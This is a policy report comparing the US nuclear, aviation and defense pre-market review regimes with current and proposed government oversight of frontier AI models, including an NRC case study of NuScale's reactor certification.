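# Government Insight Before Release: Nuclear, Defense and Aircraft Oversight as Precedents for Frontier AI

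## What it means for a government to see a product before it is sold

Pre-market oversight is regulation that takes place before a product reaches its users. Most goods get very little of it. A company designs a chair or an office program, sells it, and hears from the government only if something goes wrong. A few products get much more, because a failure could kill many people at once or because the government plans to use them. In the United States, staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) study a reactor design years before anyone builds it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) follows a new airliner from early design through its flight tests, and Defense Department officials review a weapon's design before the contractor builds it.

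Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. A handful of companies train them, using very large amounts of computing power and mostly private money, and no US federal agency has to approve one before it goes on sale. One argument for looking earlier is that a release can be hard to undo. An airline can ground a faulty aircraft, but nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model) are in circulation. Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted them on multiple websites (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023).

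### Knowing and permitting

Pre-market insight is a government's knowledge of a product while its maker is still designing and testing it. Approval is the government permission that the law requires before anyone may build, sell or use the product. The two often go together, but either can exist without the other.

The current US arrangement for frontier models gives the government only insight. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tests models before release under agreements with their developers. CAISI announced the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. A month later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which companies may give the government up to 30 days with their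 most capable models before wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* described the scheme as voluntary, with no licensing or pre-clearance requirement. A government tester who found something alarming could tell the developer and warn colleagues, but the order gives nobody the power to stop the release.

A new mobile phone is close to the opposite case. Its maker may not sell it in the United States without an equipment authorization under Federal Communications Commission rules. A laboratory measures the radio emissions of a finished sample, and a certification body checks the results against fixed limits. Nobody in government follows the phone's design, since that isn't needed to prevent radio interference.

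NASA's commercial crew program combines approval with insight. NASA buys rides to the International Space Station on spacecraft that Boeing and SpaceX design, and it certifies that each company's system meets its requirements. *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes repeated delays in that process. According to NASA's *Commercial Programs to SPARC* (2019), the agency controls about 550 requirements for commercial crew, compared with 10,000 to 12,000 for the Space Shuttle. The companies control the more detailed requirements, which NASA has insight into but does not insist on approving. NASA said it divided control this way to let the companies decide faster and to control costs.

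An earlier phase of the same program showed the weakness of insight without approval. NASA then funded the companies through Space Act Agreements, which are looser than ordinary procurement contracts. The companies defined their own requirements for the main design reviews, and NASA reviewed them and concurred. The NASA Office of Inspector General warned that such agreements limited the agency's ability to dictate specific design and safety requirements during development. An engineer in that position can see a fault but have no sure way to get it fixed. With approval but no insight, an official can reject a finished product but must judge it from whatever the maker chooses to hand over.

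Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, also distinguished what they called visibility from licensing. They listed four ways for a regulator to gain visibility: voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting, audits, and protection for whistleblowers. They argued that governments could start on these at once. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk AI activities, and only where other approaches looked inadequate.

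### Licensor, certifier, customer

A government that examines a product before it is sold usually does so in one of three roles, and the role determines what it can do about what it finds.

The NRC licenses civilian power reactors. Nobody may build or run one without its permission, which comes with continuing duties and inspections for as long as the plant operates. A company can apply first for a permit to build and then for a license to operate, or apply for a combined license that covers both.

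The FAA acts as a certifier for aircraft makers. It compares a design with published airworthiness standards and, if the design meets them, issues a type certificate. The finding concerns the design, so it applies to every aircraft the factory builds to that design. This role overlaps somewhat with the NRC's, because the NRC can also certify a standard reactor design apart from any site.

As a customer, the Defense Department states what it needs, pays a contractor to develop it, and can stop paying. Its officials attend the preliminary and critical design reviews, the two main technical reviews of a weapon's design. The Journal of Space Commerce, a trade newsletter, describes resident staff of the Defense Contract Management Agency overseeing quality and schedule in real time inside the plants of companies such as Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. A customer needs no statute to ask for this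 access because it can write it into the contract. But the access tends to be limited to work the customer funds. In the commercial crew program, NASA paid Boeing and SpaceX to reach critical design review, but its budget did not cover the same milestone for a third company, Sierra Nevada.

The US government does not fully hold any of these roles toward frontier AI developers. It buys AI services, but it does not commission, license or certify the models.

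### How a frontier model comes into being

Development begins with pre-training. The company collects an enormous amount of text and other data and trains a neural network on it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. Training runs for weeks or months on thousands of chips. During this time, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

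After pre-training, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the company trains it further on examples, ratings and practice problems so that it follows instructions, uses tools and declines certain requests. Engineers may produce many checkpoints at this stage and choose among them late in the process. They also add safeguards to prevent harmful use or behavior, including refusals trained into the model, separate classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring of accounts, and limits on who gets access. The company can change several of these safeguards without changing the weights.

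A company's staff may work with a model long before the public sees it. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that this internal use, together with small trials, blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it. Some models may never go on general sale because the developer uses them to create something else to sell. Thieves can also take a model's weights before release. Each of these is a reason to doubt that a government should wait until the release date to start looking.

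A model's capabilities also change after release. Customers fine-tune it (train it a little more on their own data), connect it to search engines and other software, and find better ways to prompt it. Some time after early models came out, researchers discovered that simply telling a model to think step by step improved its problem-solving.

The table sets the four products side by side.

| Product | Path from idea to use | When the US government first sees it | What the government can withhold |
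|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Concept; talks with NRC staff; formal application; construction; operation | At optional meetings before the application, or else at the application | Permission to build and to operate |
| Airliner | Concept; application to the FAA; detailed design; ground and flight tests; type certificate; production; airline service | Around the time of the application, while the design is still moving | The type certificate |
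| Weapon | Military requirement; proposals; development contract; design reviews; prototypes and tests; production; service | Before a design exists, since officials write the requirement | The next payment, and the order itself |
| Frontier model | Data and computing power; pre-training; post-training; internal use; testing and safeguards; release; updates | Typically shortly before release, and only if the developer agrees | Nothing, under the 2026 order |

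### Who makes the comparison, and how researchers chose their cases

Anderljung and colleagues compared frontier AI to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, which all require government permission. They also cited experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may fly them, even for tests. But they warned that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology and strengthen the companies already in the lead.

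Not every developer or scholar accepts the parallel. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing from a British research body, drew lessons from medicines, transport, food and nuclear energy but conceded that "there is no perfect analogue for AI". It also argued, citing the scholars Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, that many risks come from a particular system in a particular setting rather than from the underlying model's capabilities. If that is right, even a thorough inspection of the model before release will miss much of the harm. The objection in Washington is more about the burden of regulation. Trump opened the 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, by refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

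Researchers who did look for precedents mostly picked them by intuition. That was the complaint of Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, a survey of US federal agencies for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They scored agencies on five measures instead:

- how many binding words, such as "shall" and "must", their regulations contain;
- what share of their staff hold doctorates;
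- how heavily they have fined companies in the S&P 500 since 2000;
- how often their regulations use terms for risk assessment;
- how often their regulations use terms for the analysis of uncertainty.

They then kept the regulators at or above the 95th percentile overall, a cut-off they admitted was arbitrary. The Environmental Protection Agency scored nearly twice as high as the next agency on a scale that preserves the distances between scores. The list also included the NRC at the 98th percentile, the FAA at the 96th and the Defense Department at the 95th.

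This support is weaker than it looks, because counting words in regulations is a crude way to find a good precedent. By the study's own account, rules on hemp production and locomotive horns were among the highest-scoring regulations. The Food and Drug Administration scored zero on uncertainty, although two of the five experts interviewed for the study had named it as an agency that handles uncertainty well. The Defense Department's highest-scoring regulation concerns radiation doses among people who took part in atmospheric nuclear tests, which has no bearing on how the department buys weapons. The study also tried to measure attention to rare catastrophes, the kind of risk that worries many people about frontier AI, but discarded the results as unreliable.

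The list is a set of suggestions for further study, not a ranking, and it is useful as such. But none of the five measures covers how early an agency sees a product. The better reason to study reactors, aircraft and weapons is that in all three fields officials see the product years before it enters service.

### Four questions for any borrowed method

A method that works well for reactors can fail for AI models because it depends on a feature of reactors that nobody wrote down. Asking four questions reveals most of these unstated conditions.

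1. Is there a fixed design? Reviewers of an aircraft can tie their findings to a particular set of drawings and ask about any departure from it. A frontier developer may still be choosing among checkpoints in the final weeks, and may alter the safeguards after that.

2. Is there a standard to test the product against? The FAA's airworthiness rules for large airliners were in force long before the next airliner reached the drawing board. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues found no robust, comprehensive suite of tests for dangerous capabilities. Testers have built a great deal since, but no federal rule states what result a model must achieve before its developer may release it.

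3. Does development wait for the review? A utility cannot build a reactor while its construction permit is pending, and a weapons contractor may not get the next stage of funding until it has passed a design review. An AI company can go on using a model internally, and start training its successor, while outside testers are still at work. If they take too long, they will deliver an accurate account of a model that the company has already replaced. The drafters of the 2026 order faced a version of this problem when they cut the proposed access window from 90 days to 30.

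4. Does the company need the government's permission or money? Reactor vendors, aircraft makers and weapons contractors all need one or the other, so they cooperate even when the review is slow and unpleasant. Frontier developers in the United States need neither to release a model, and what they show the government before release is largely up to them.

Congress could require a license or make developers hold a model back until a review is over. But passing a law would not produce a reliable test, and any license that depended on such a test would be weaker without one.

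## Finding the legal power to look

Reactor vendors, aircraft makers and weapons contractors cooperate because they need the government's permission or its money. The legal duties behind that cooperation differ by regime.

### Why companies in the older regimes open their doors

For reactors, the license requirement comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. An applicant must supply whatever technical information the commission considers necessary, and the commission can demand more at any time until the license expires. Its staff seldom have to compel disclosure, because a company that withholds a safety calculation damages its own application.

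Aviation law provides the same power to inspect, but less directly. An airline cannot put an aircraft into service without an airworthiness certificate, and a new airliner normally gets one only if it conforms to a design that has an FAA type certificate. FAA rules require a manufacturer applying for a type certificate to allow any inspection and any ground or flight test the agency needs to check compliance.

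A defense contractor agrees to inspection when it signs a contract. Standard clauses let the government inspect and test goods during production and let federal auditors examine cost records. A separate list in the contract names the drawings, test reports and software documents that the contractor must deliver, and other clauses define what the government may do with them. Much of this does not apply when the Defense Department buys an ordinary commercial product.

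Such consent also avoids a constitutional problem. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace inspectors generally need a warrant if an employer turns them away, except in closely regulated trades such as gun dealing. Trade secrets raise a second problem. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Court held that a company that submits secrets in return for permission to sell, knowing how the government may use them, cannot later claim that the government took its property. It could have a claim over data submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality. A law compelling access to frontier models would therefore need to provide a way to go to court when a developer refuses, and set clear terms for handling weights and training methods.

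### Access by agreement

No federal law requires developers to show the government a model before releasing it. CAISI's agreements with five developers are voluntary. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, covered access to major new models before and after release and joint research on testing. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes measurement standards and has no power to regulate AI companies, so a developer that stopped cooperating would face no regulatory penalty.

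In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a second channel, focused mainly on hacking. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Critics object to the secrecy. Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access, under conditions that protect confidentiality and intellectual property, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get the model early.

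Under the order, the access period is up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Press accounts usually describe it as up to 30 days before public release. If a company gives a model to selected banks and utilities first and to the public two months later, the government gets access before the banks and utilities do. But the order covers only models that pass the cyber threshold, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

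Under Section 3(c), the order gives officials no authority to create a licensing or preclearance requirement. Congress can still pass a licensing law, and a separate clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact.

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they met the deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on the day the White House was due to brief them, and that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join without being able to read the framework. CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it on September 10, and that OpenAI had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model. Participants do not have to disclose that they took part or what the testers found. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil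 liberties group, asked for the text to be released.

At the end of September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk for xAI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described the accord as voluntary and largely about measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, though it left open the possibility of later regulation. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". An auditor hired by the company may see a great deal, but the government learns only what the company or the auditor passes on.

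### The reporting duty of 2023

The US government briefly required frontier AI developers to report to it. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defense. The order covered any company developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Each company had to tell the Commerce Department about its training runs, who held the model weights and how it protected them, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report those too.

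This duty could apply before a model existed, because an intention to train one was enough to trigger it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly and to cover activities planned for the following six months, but it never finalized the rule. Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

The duty had two weaknesses. Its legal basis was a statute meant for surveying industrial capacity, and a company could have argued in court that the statute did not cover routine safety oversight of commercial software. The duty also depended on a president's signature, so it lasted about fifteen months. The NRC's power to demand documents has remained in force under every president since Gerald Ford because Congress would have to repeal it.

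### State and European duties

The existing compulsory rules come from states and the European Union. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a report on a new model by the time they deploy it. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar publication duties. Illinois legislators passed a frontier model bill, SB 315, in 2026. All of these measures give officials documents, but none provides for a state tester to examine a model. California's quarterly summary comes closest to pre-market insight because it covers models that may never go on sale.

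The EU's AI Act goes further than the 2023 US order. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, one tenth of the US threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice can be due before training ends. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks and protect it from theft.

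Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough to judge compliance, run its own evaluation with access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require the Commission to approve each model before sale. Most of the Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market, so a model that a US developer uses only internally can fall outside them.

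### What the bills and blueprints would change

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. The text in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models above 10²⁶ operations and places developers in tiers. The duties increase with the size of the company, measured over the previous 36 months:

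| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties that bear on insight |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a covered model | Publish a report on each new model at or before deployment; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish a risk framework; register with the Commerce Department; hire a yearly auditor; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
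| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verification organization, with access to unredacted records, staff and systems |

Under the registration rule, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a license requirement, but the statement contains little more than names, addresses, owners and contacts. The Commerce Department would learn who was building frontier models but nothing about the models themselves.

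The independent verifiers would do most of the inspecting. At least every six months, they would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time on whether the developer's safety practices are adequate, including for internal use. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and could order an extra assessment, for example after a serious incident. Verifiers would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

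The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes provisional orders that expire after 45 days and final ones that expire after 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could go to the federal courts in Washington. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day. Federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this process.

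The bill would leave three gaps in what the government can learn about a model before release. First, it gives government testers no right of access to the model, so the Secretary would have to act on what verifiers and companies report. Second, it would take effect slowly. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the first one with spare capacity was licensed. If the department met its deadline exactly, that would be about eighteen months after enactment, and a whole generation of models could pass in that time. Third, the Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so a developer may eventually build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the department could not bring it under the law without going back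 to Congress.

The bill came out of a much larger text, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft ran to 269 pages, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It already included independent verifiers, transparency duties and incident reports. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also lists whistleblower protections, which do not appear in the sponsors' summary of the July bill. That is a loss for government insight, because an employee may know about a problem that no document mentions. The draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

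Two developers have published their own plans. OpenAI's blueprint would make testing mandatory and set a deadline for the testers, but would not let the government block a release. The deadline protects the company from an endless review. If the tests went badly, the government would have a warning but would have to rely on persuasion, publicity or some other law to act on it.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further, arguing that transparency alone is no longer enough and that government should have legal authority to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Its rules would apply above 10²⁵ operations, and only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Developers would have to test their models and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review. Fines would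 depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Under the company's draft bill, a court could halt a model, but only at a high threshold of harm.

Letting a judge decide guards against an administration that wants to punish a company for its politics. But it takes time, and the government would need good evidence about an unreleased model before it went to court. Anthropic proposed independent evaluators and a right for a designated agency to request details of a developer's security program, but neither is the same as letting government staff test the model.

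Other bills in Congress would apply at different points. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Senator Mark Warner has proposed a process led by NIST to test and verify models, which comes closest to giving government testers a basis in statute. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. A pause would give a future agency time to prepare, but developers have more reason to fight it than the other proposals.

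The table compares the main arrangements on who sees what, when they see it, and who can stop a release.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | When | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Government testers use the model | Before and after release, if the developer agrees | Nobody |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies use a model that passes the cyber threshold | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under the order |
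| California's SB 53 | The public reads reports; a state office reads internal-use summaries | At or before deployment; normally every three months for internal use | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | The Commission reads documents and can run its own evaluation | Notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold; further demands afterwards | The Commission, by requiring the provider to restrict or withdraw the model |
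| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Licensed verifiers examine the largest developers; the Commerce Department reads their reports | At least every six months | The Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Testers examine the model under a mandatory scheme | Before release, to a deadline | Nobody |
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | Independent evaluators review the company's tests and risk reports | Regularly | A court, at a high threshold of harm |

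### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these federal proposals had become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a record of the bill's progress as of September, listed no action after its referral to two House committees the day it was introduced. The bill had gained 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, but any bill that has not passed when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

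They will start again in a different Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Those majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump has resisted anything he thinks would slow the industry. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The new version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. In early December the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill.

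Much of the argument is about state law. Section 9 of the July bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan published a summary on November 19 under which federal rules would be a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wants one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quoted Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposes a three-year block on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The danger for a government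 that wants to see models early is that Congress could remove the few existing compulsory duties before a working federal system replaces them.

### Voluntary access or compulsion

The best argument for voluntary access is that it is already in place. CAISI signed up five developers without a statute, and officials wrote the framework under the 2026 order in two months. Congress has spent longer than that on the FRONTIER Act without a committee vote, and the bill's verifiers would need another year or more to start work. A voluntary scheme can also change its tests as soon as they stop being useful, while an agency would have to propose a new rule and take comments. Engineers may speak more openly to testers who cannot fine them. There is also no agreed standard for a safe frontier model, so a mandatory review could become paperwork that protects the companies big enough to afford it.

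This argument is strong while every leading developer wants to cooperate, but weaker for a developer that doesn't, whose model may be the one that most needs examining. A company under pressure from a rival can shorten the testers' time, submit an early checkpoint or skip testing, and under the 2026 framework the public might never find out. Cooperation also varies with politics, as the short-lived 2023 reporting duty showed. And a company that gives testers a month puts itself at a disadvantage to a less careful competitor, whereas a legal duty would bind both.

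Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for frontier developers, told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand why the models do what they do. If that is right, testers need more time and deeper access each year, while a developer racing its competitors has reasons to offer less.

The hardest objection for supporters of compulsion to answer is that it may discourage candor. A developer that expects regulators to use every awkward result against it may run fewer tests or write less down. The older regimes reduce that problem because a company that hides a fault risks losing a permission it badly wants. A law on frontier models could achieve part of the same effect by punishing concealment heavily and treating promptly reported problems leniently.

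The lack of an agreed safety standard weakens the case for licensing much more than the case for requiring developers to give testers access. CAISI's staff already examine models without a federal standard for passing. Congress could make that access compulsory for the largest developers, reserve the power to halt a model for the narrow emergencies described in the FRONTIER Act, and postpone the decision on licensing until the tests are good enough to support it.

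## Starting early: how the NRC reviews a new reactor design

No law requires a reactor company to talk to the NRC before it applies for a license. Developers of new designs do so anyway, often for years, because they will need the agency's approval and want to know what it will ask for. This pre-application engagement is voluntary, like CAISI's agreements with AI developers, but a compulsory review follows it.

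### Before the application

According to the NRC's *Pre-application Process*, a guide on the agency's website, a company normally begins with a letter of intent that describes the project and its timetable. The staff then open a project number and start charging for their time. They do the same if a company skips the letter but asks for comments on a document.

Next, the company writes a regulatory engagement plan. It describes the technology, the applications the company expects to file and when, and the points where the design does not fit existing rules. *Industry Guideline for Development of a Regulatory Engagement Plan* (2018), a working draft from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, stresses that the plan is voluntary and is not part of the later application. Many companies also pair their managers with NRC counterparts at each level so that engineers can escalate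 disagreements. The plans also help the NRC, which has asked developers for their schedules through fiscal 2028 so that it can coordinate the early work.

After a public kickoff meeting, the developer and NRC staff work mainly through further meetings, white papers and topical reports. The developer uses a white paper to ask for the staff's view on a question, such as whether a rule applies to the design. It submits a topical report to request approval of a single safety subject, such as a computer model of an accident, and later applications can cite the approved report.

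A complex topical report can take NRC staff up to two years to review. They check that it is complete, draft an evaluation with gaps where information is missing, and send the company written questions to fill them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress set up to check the staff's work, may also examine the report. Simpler reports take six months to a year.

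Before filing, a company can ask for a readiness assessment of its draft application. The NRC's *Preapplication Readiness Assessment* (2020), which gives instructions to staff, recommends doing this at least six months ahead. The company makes available the full draft, its supporting reports, sample calculations and people who can answer questions. Reviewers look for missing information and for novel features that could slow the review, and send a report within 45 days. They may not make safety findings or tell the company what to write to make the application acceptable, because the staff could then end up reviewing their own work.

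How much a developer can rely on an early answer depends on its form. The NRC's *A Regulatory Review Roadmap For Non-Light Water Reactors* (2017), a guide for designers of reactors cooled by something other than ordinary water, explains the differences. The staff's findings do not bind the Commission, the five presidential appointees who head the agency. The roadmap also covers the standard design approval, a staff approval that stops short of certification. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2019), a think tank that favors advanced reactors, called this approval a useful step but noted that later hearings can reconsider what it settles.

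| What the company receives | Does it bind the staff? | Can the Commission or a hearing reopen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comments at a meeting | No | Yes |
| Reply to a white paper | Usually not, though a formal reply can contain findings | Yes |
| Readiness assessment report | No | Yes |
| Approved topical report | Yes, while the design and any conditions still hold | Yes |
| Standard design approval | Yes, while the information still applies | Yes |
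| Design certification | Yes | Only under the NRC's rules for changing a certification |

The company pays for nearly all of this. Under the NRC's *Topical Report Submittal Procedure*, it normally covers the full cost of a topical report review. Industry fees account for about $929 million of the NRC's $1,001 million budget for fiscal 2026. Most technical meetings are open to the public unless they deal with trade secrets or security. A company that files a proprietary topical report also files a public version with the secrets blanked out, and the staff can refuse a request to withhold a whole page to protect a few numbers.

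The NRC's *Pre-application Engagement to Optimize Advanced Reactors Application Reviews* (2021), a draft that did not represent an official position, proposed a review schedule at least six months shorter than normal for companies that completed the full pre-application program. The program included topical reports on seven subjects, including fuel testing, quality assurance and accident analysis. The shorter schedule depended on the design staying much the same. In an earlier version, *Preapplication Engagement to Optimize Application Reviews*, the staff warned that a substantive change could invalidate approvals they had already given.

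### From application to certified design

When a company applies for certification of a standard design, NRC staff first conduct an acceptance review to decide whether the application is complete enough to examine. If it is, they docket it, which means they formally open the case.

During the technical review, the staff send the company requests for additional information, and its answers become part of the formal record. The staff also audit calculations and test results in the company's own files before deciding what they need on the record. They then write a safety evaluation chapter by chapter, first with unresolved items and then in final form. The advisory committee reads the evaluation and gives the Commission its opinion.

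A certification is a federal regulation, so the NRC must then publish a proposed rule, take public comments and respond to them. The finished rule lasts 15 years. A utility that wants to build the design cites the rule in its application, and opponents cannot use the licensing case to contest issues the rule settled, as Fortune (2023) reported about NuScale's design. The NRC has a procedure for changing a certified design.

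Certification covers a design on paper, and builders make mistakes. Each certification therefore lists inspections, tests and analyses, with the criterion the finished plant must meet on each. The builder carries them out while NRC inspectors, some of whom work at the site full time, check the work. The plant cannot start operating until the Commission finds that it has met every criterion. In 2021, a special inspection at the Vogtle plant in Georgia found that workers had not properly separated electrical cables serving backup safety equipment, a fault that no review of the drawings could have found.

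### NuScale: fourteen years from first contact to certification

NuScale Power designed a small reactor that customers could install in groups of up to 12. The reactors sit in a shared pool of water and, in an emergency, cool their cores by natural circulation, without pumps. The design was the first small modular reactor the NRC reviewed, and its record shows the benefits and limits of early engagement.

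| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2008 | NuScale begins pre-application talks |
| December 2016 | NuScale files for certification |
| March 2017 | NRC accepts the application for review |
| August 2020 | Staff finish the safety evaluation |
| July 2021 | NRC publishes the proposed rule |
| January 2023 | NRC publishes the final rule |

The staff finished their technical review within the planned 42 months. Turning it into a regulation took almost 29 more months. Most of the dates come from the NRC's rule, *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023). The date the talks started comes from Marc's *NuScale Applies for first SMR license with U.S. NRC*.

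NuScale used most of the early tools. In 2012 it sent the NRC staff a letter listing where its design departed from the usual ways of complying with the rules. In 2015 it proposed that six licensed operators run up to 12 reactors from one control room, which the existing rules did not allow. According to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*, the company submitted 14 topical reports. In one of them, it argued that the reactor could shut down and cool itself without a safety-grade electricity supply. The staff accepted the method in December 2017, and the NRC later exempted the design from its rule on emergency power. The final rule includes 17 exemptions from the general reactor regulations, so a utility that builds the design will not have to argue for them again.

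NuScale also filed before it had finished the design. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) describes a valve that prevents the emergency cooling system from opening while pressure in the reactor is still high. NuScale had left this valve out of the design it presented at the first pre-application meetings, and its tests and engineering studies were not ready when it filed. Testing during the review led to numerous design changes, and NuScale and the NRC staff spent more time and money as a result. They also disagreed about whether the safety analysis had to assume that the valve would fail, and in July 2019 the Commission decided that the analysis did not have to.

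This was one of 29 "highly challenging issues" that the staff tracked. They credited the list with getting the issues settled sooner. They also found that their own system could not match the hours they spent to the importance of each risk, and that they had never given NuScale an estimate of the total hours. The company also contributed to the delays. It asked for 60 days to answer each question, instead of the 30 the staff proposed, and met that deadline about 70 percent of the time.

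The NRC certified the design with three technical questions still open:

- **Shielding.** The application did not give enough detail on a radiation wall with large openings for steam and water pipes, so the staff could not confirm the doses that workers would receive.
- **Gas monitoring.** After an accident, a system for sampling gas might leak outside the containment, and the staff could not tell whether workers could safely close it off.
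- **Steam generators.** Water boiling inside the tubes can surge back and forth, an effect called density wave oscillation. This could break the devices that restrict the flow and damage several tubes, which could in turn interfere with emergency cooling.

The staff found the steam generator problem through changes in the wording of NuScale's application. An early revision stated that a flow restrictor at the inlet of each tube "precludes density wave oscillations". A later revision stated only that the restrictor would keep them within acceptable limits, and another only that it would reduce the potential for them. Parts of the safety evaluation relied on the earlier wording, and the staff noticed the gaps after issuing an advanced version of the evaluation. NuScale had tested the restrictors only with steady forward flow and had not validated its computer model for the oscillations. The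 NRC decided that each of the three problems was isolated enough to leave to the first company that applies to build a plant.

That decision is open to criticism. The IEER (2023), a research group critical of nuclear power, described serious safety concerns that persisted through the review. A certificate with exceptions still settles many questions, but it leaves a utility that buys the design with unfinished engineering.

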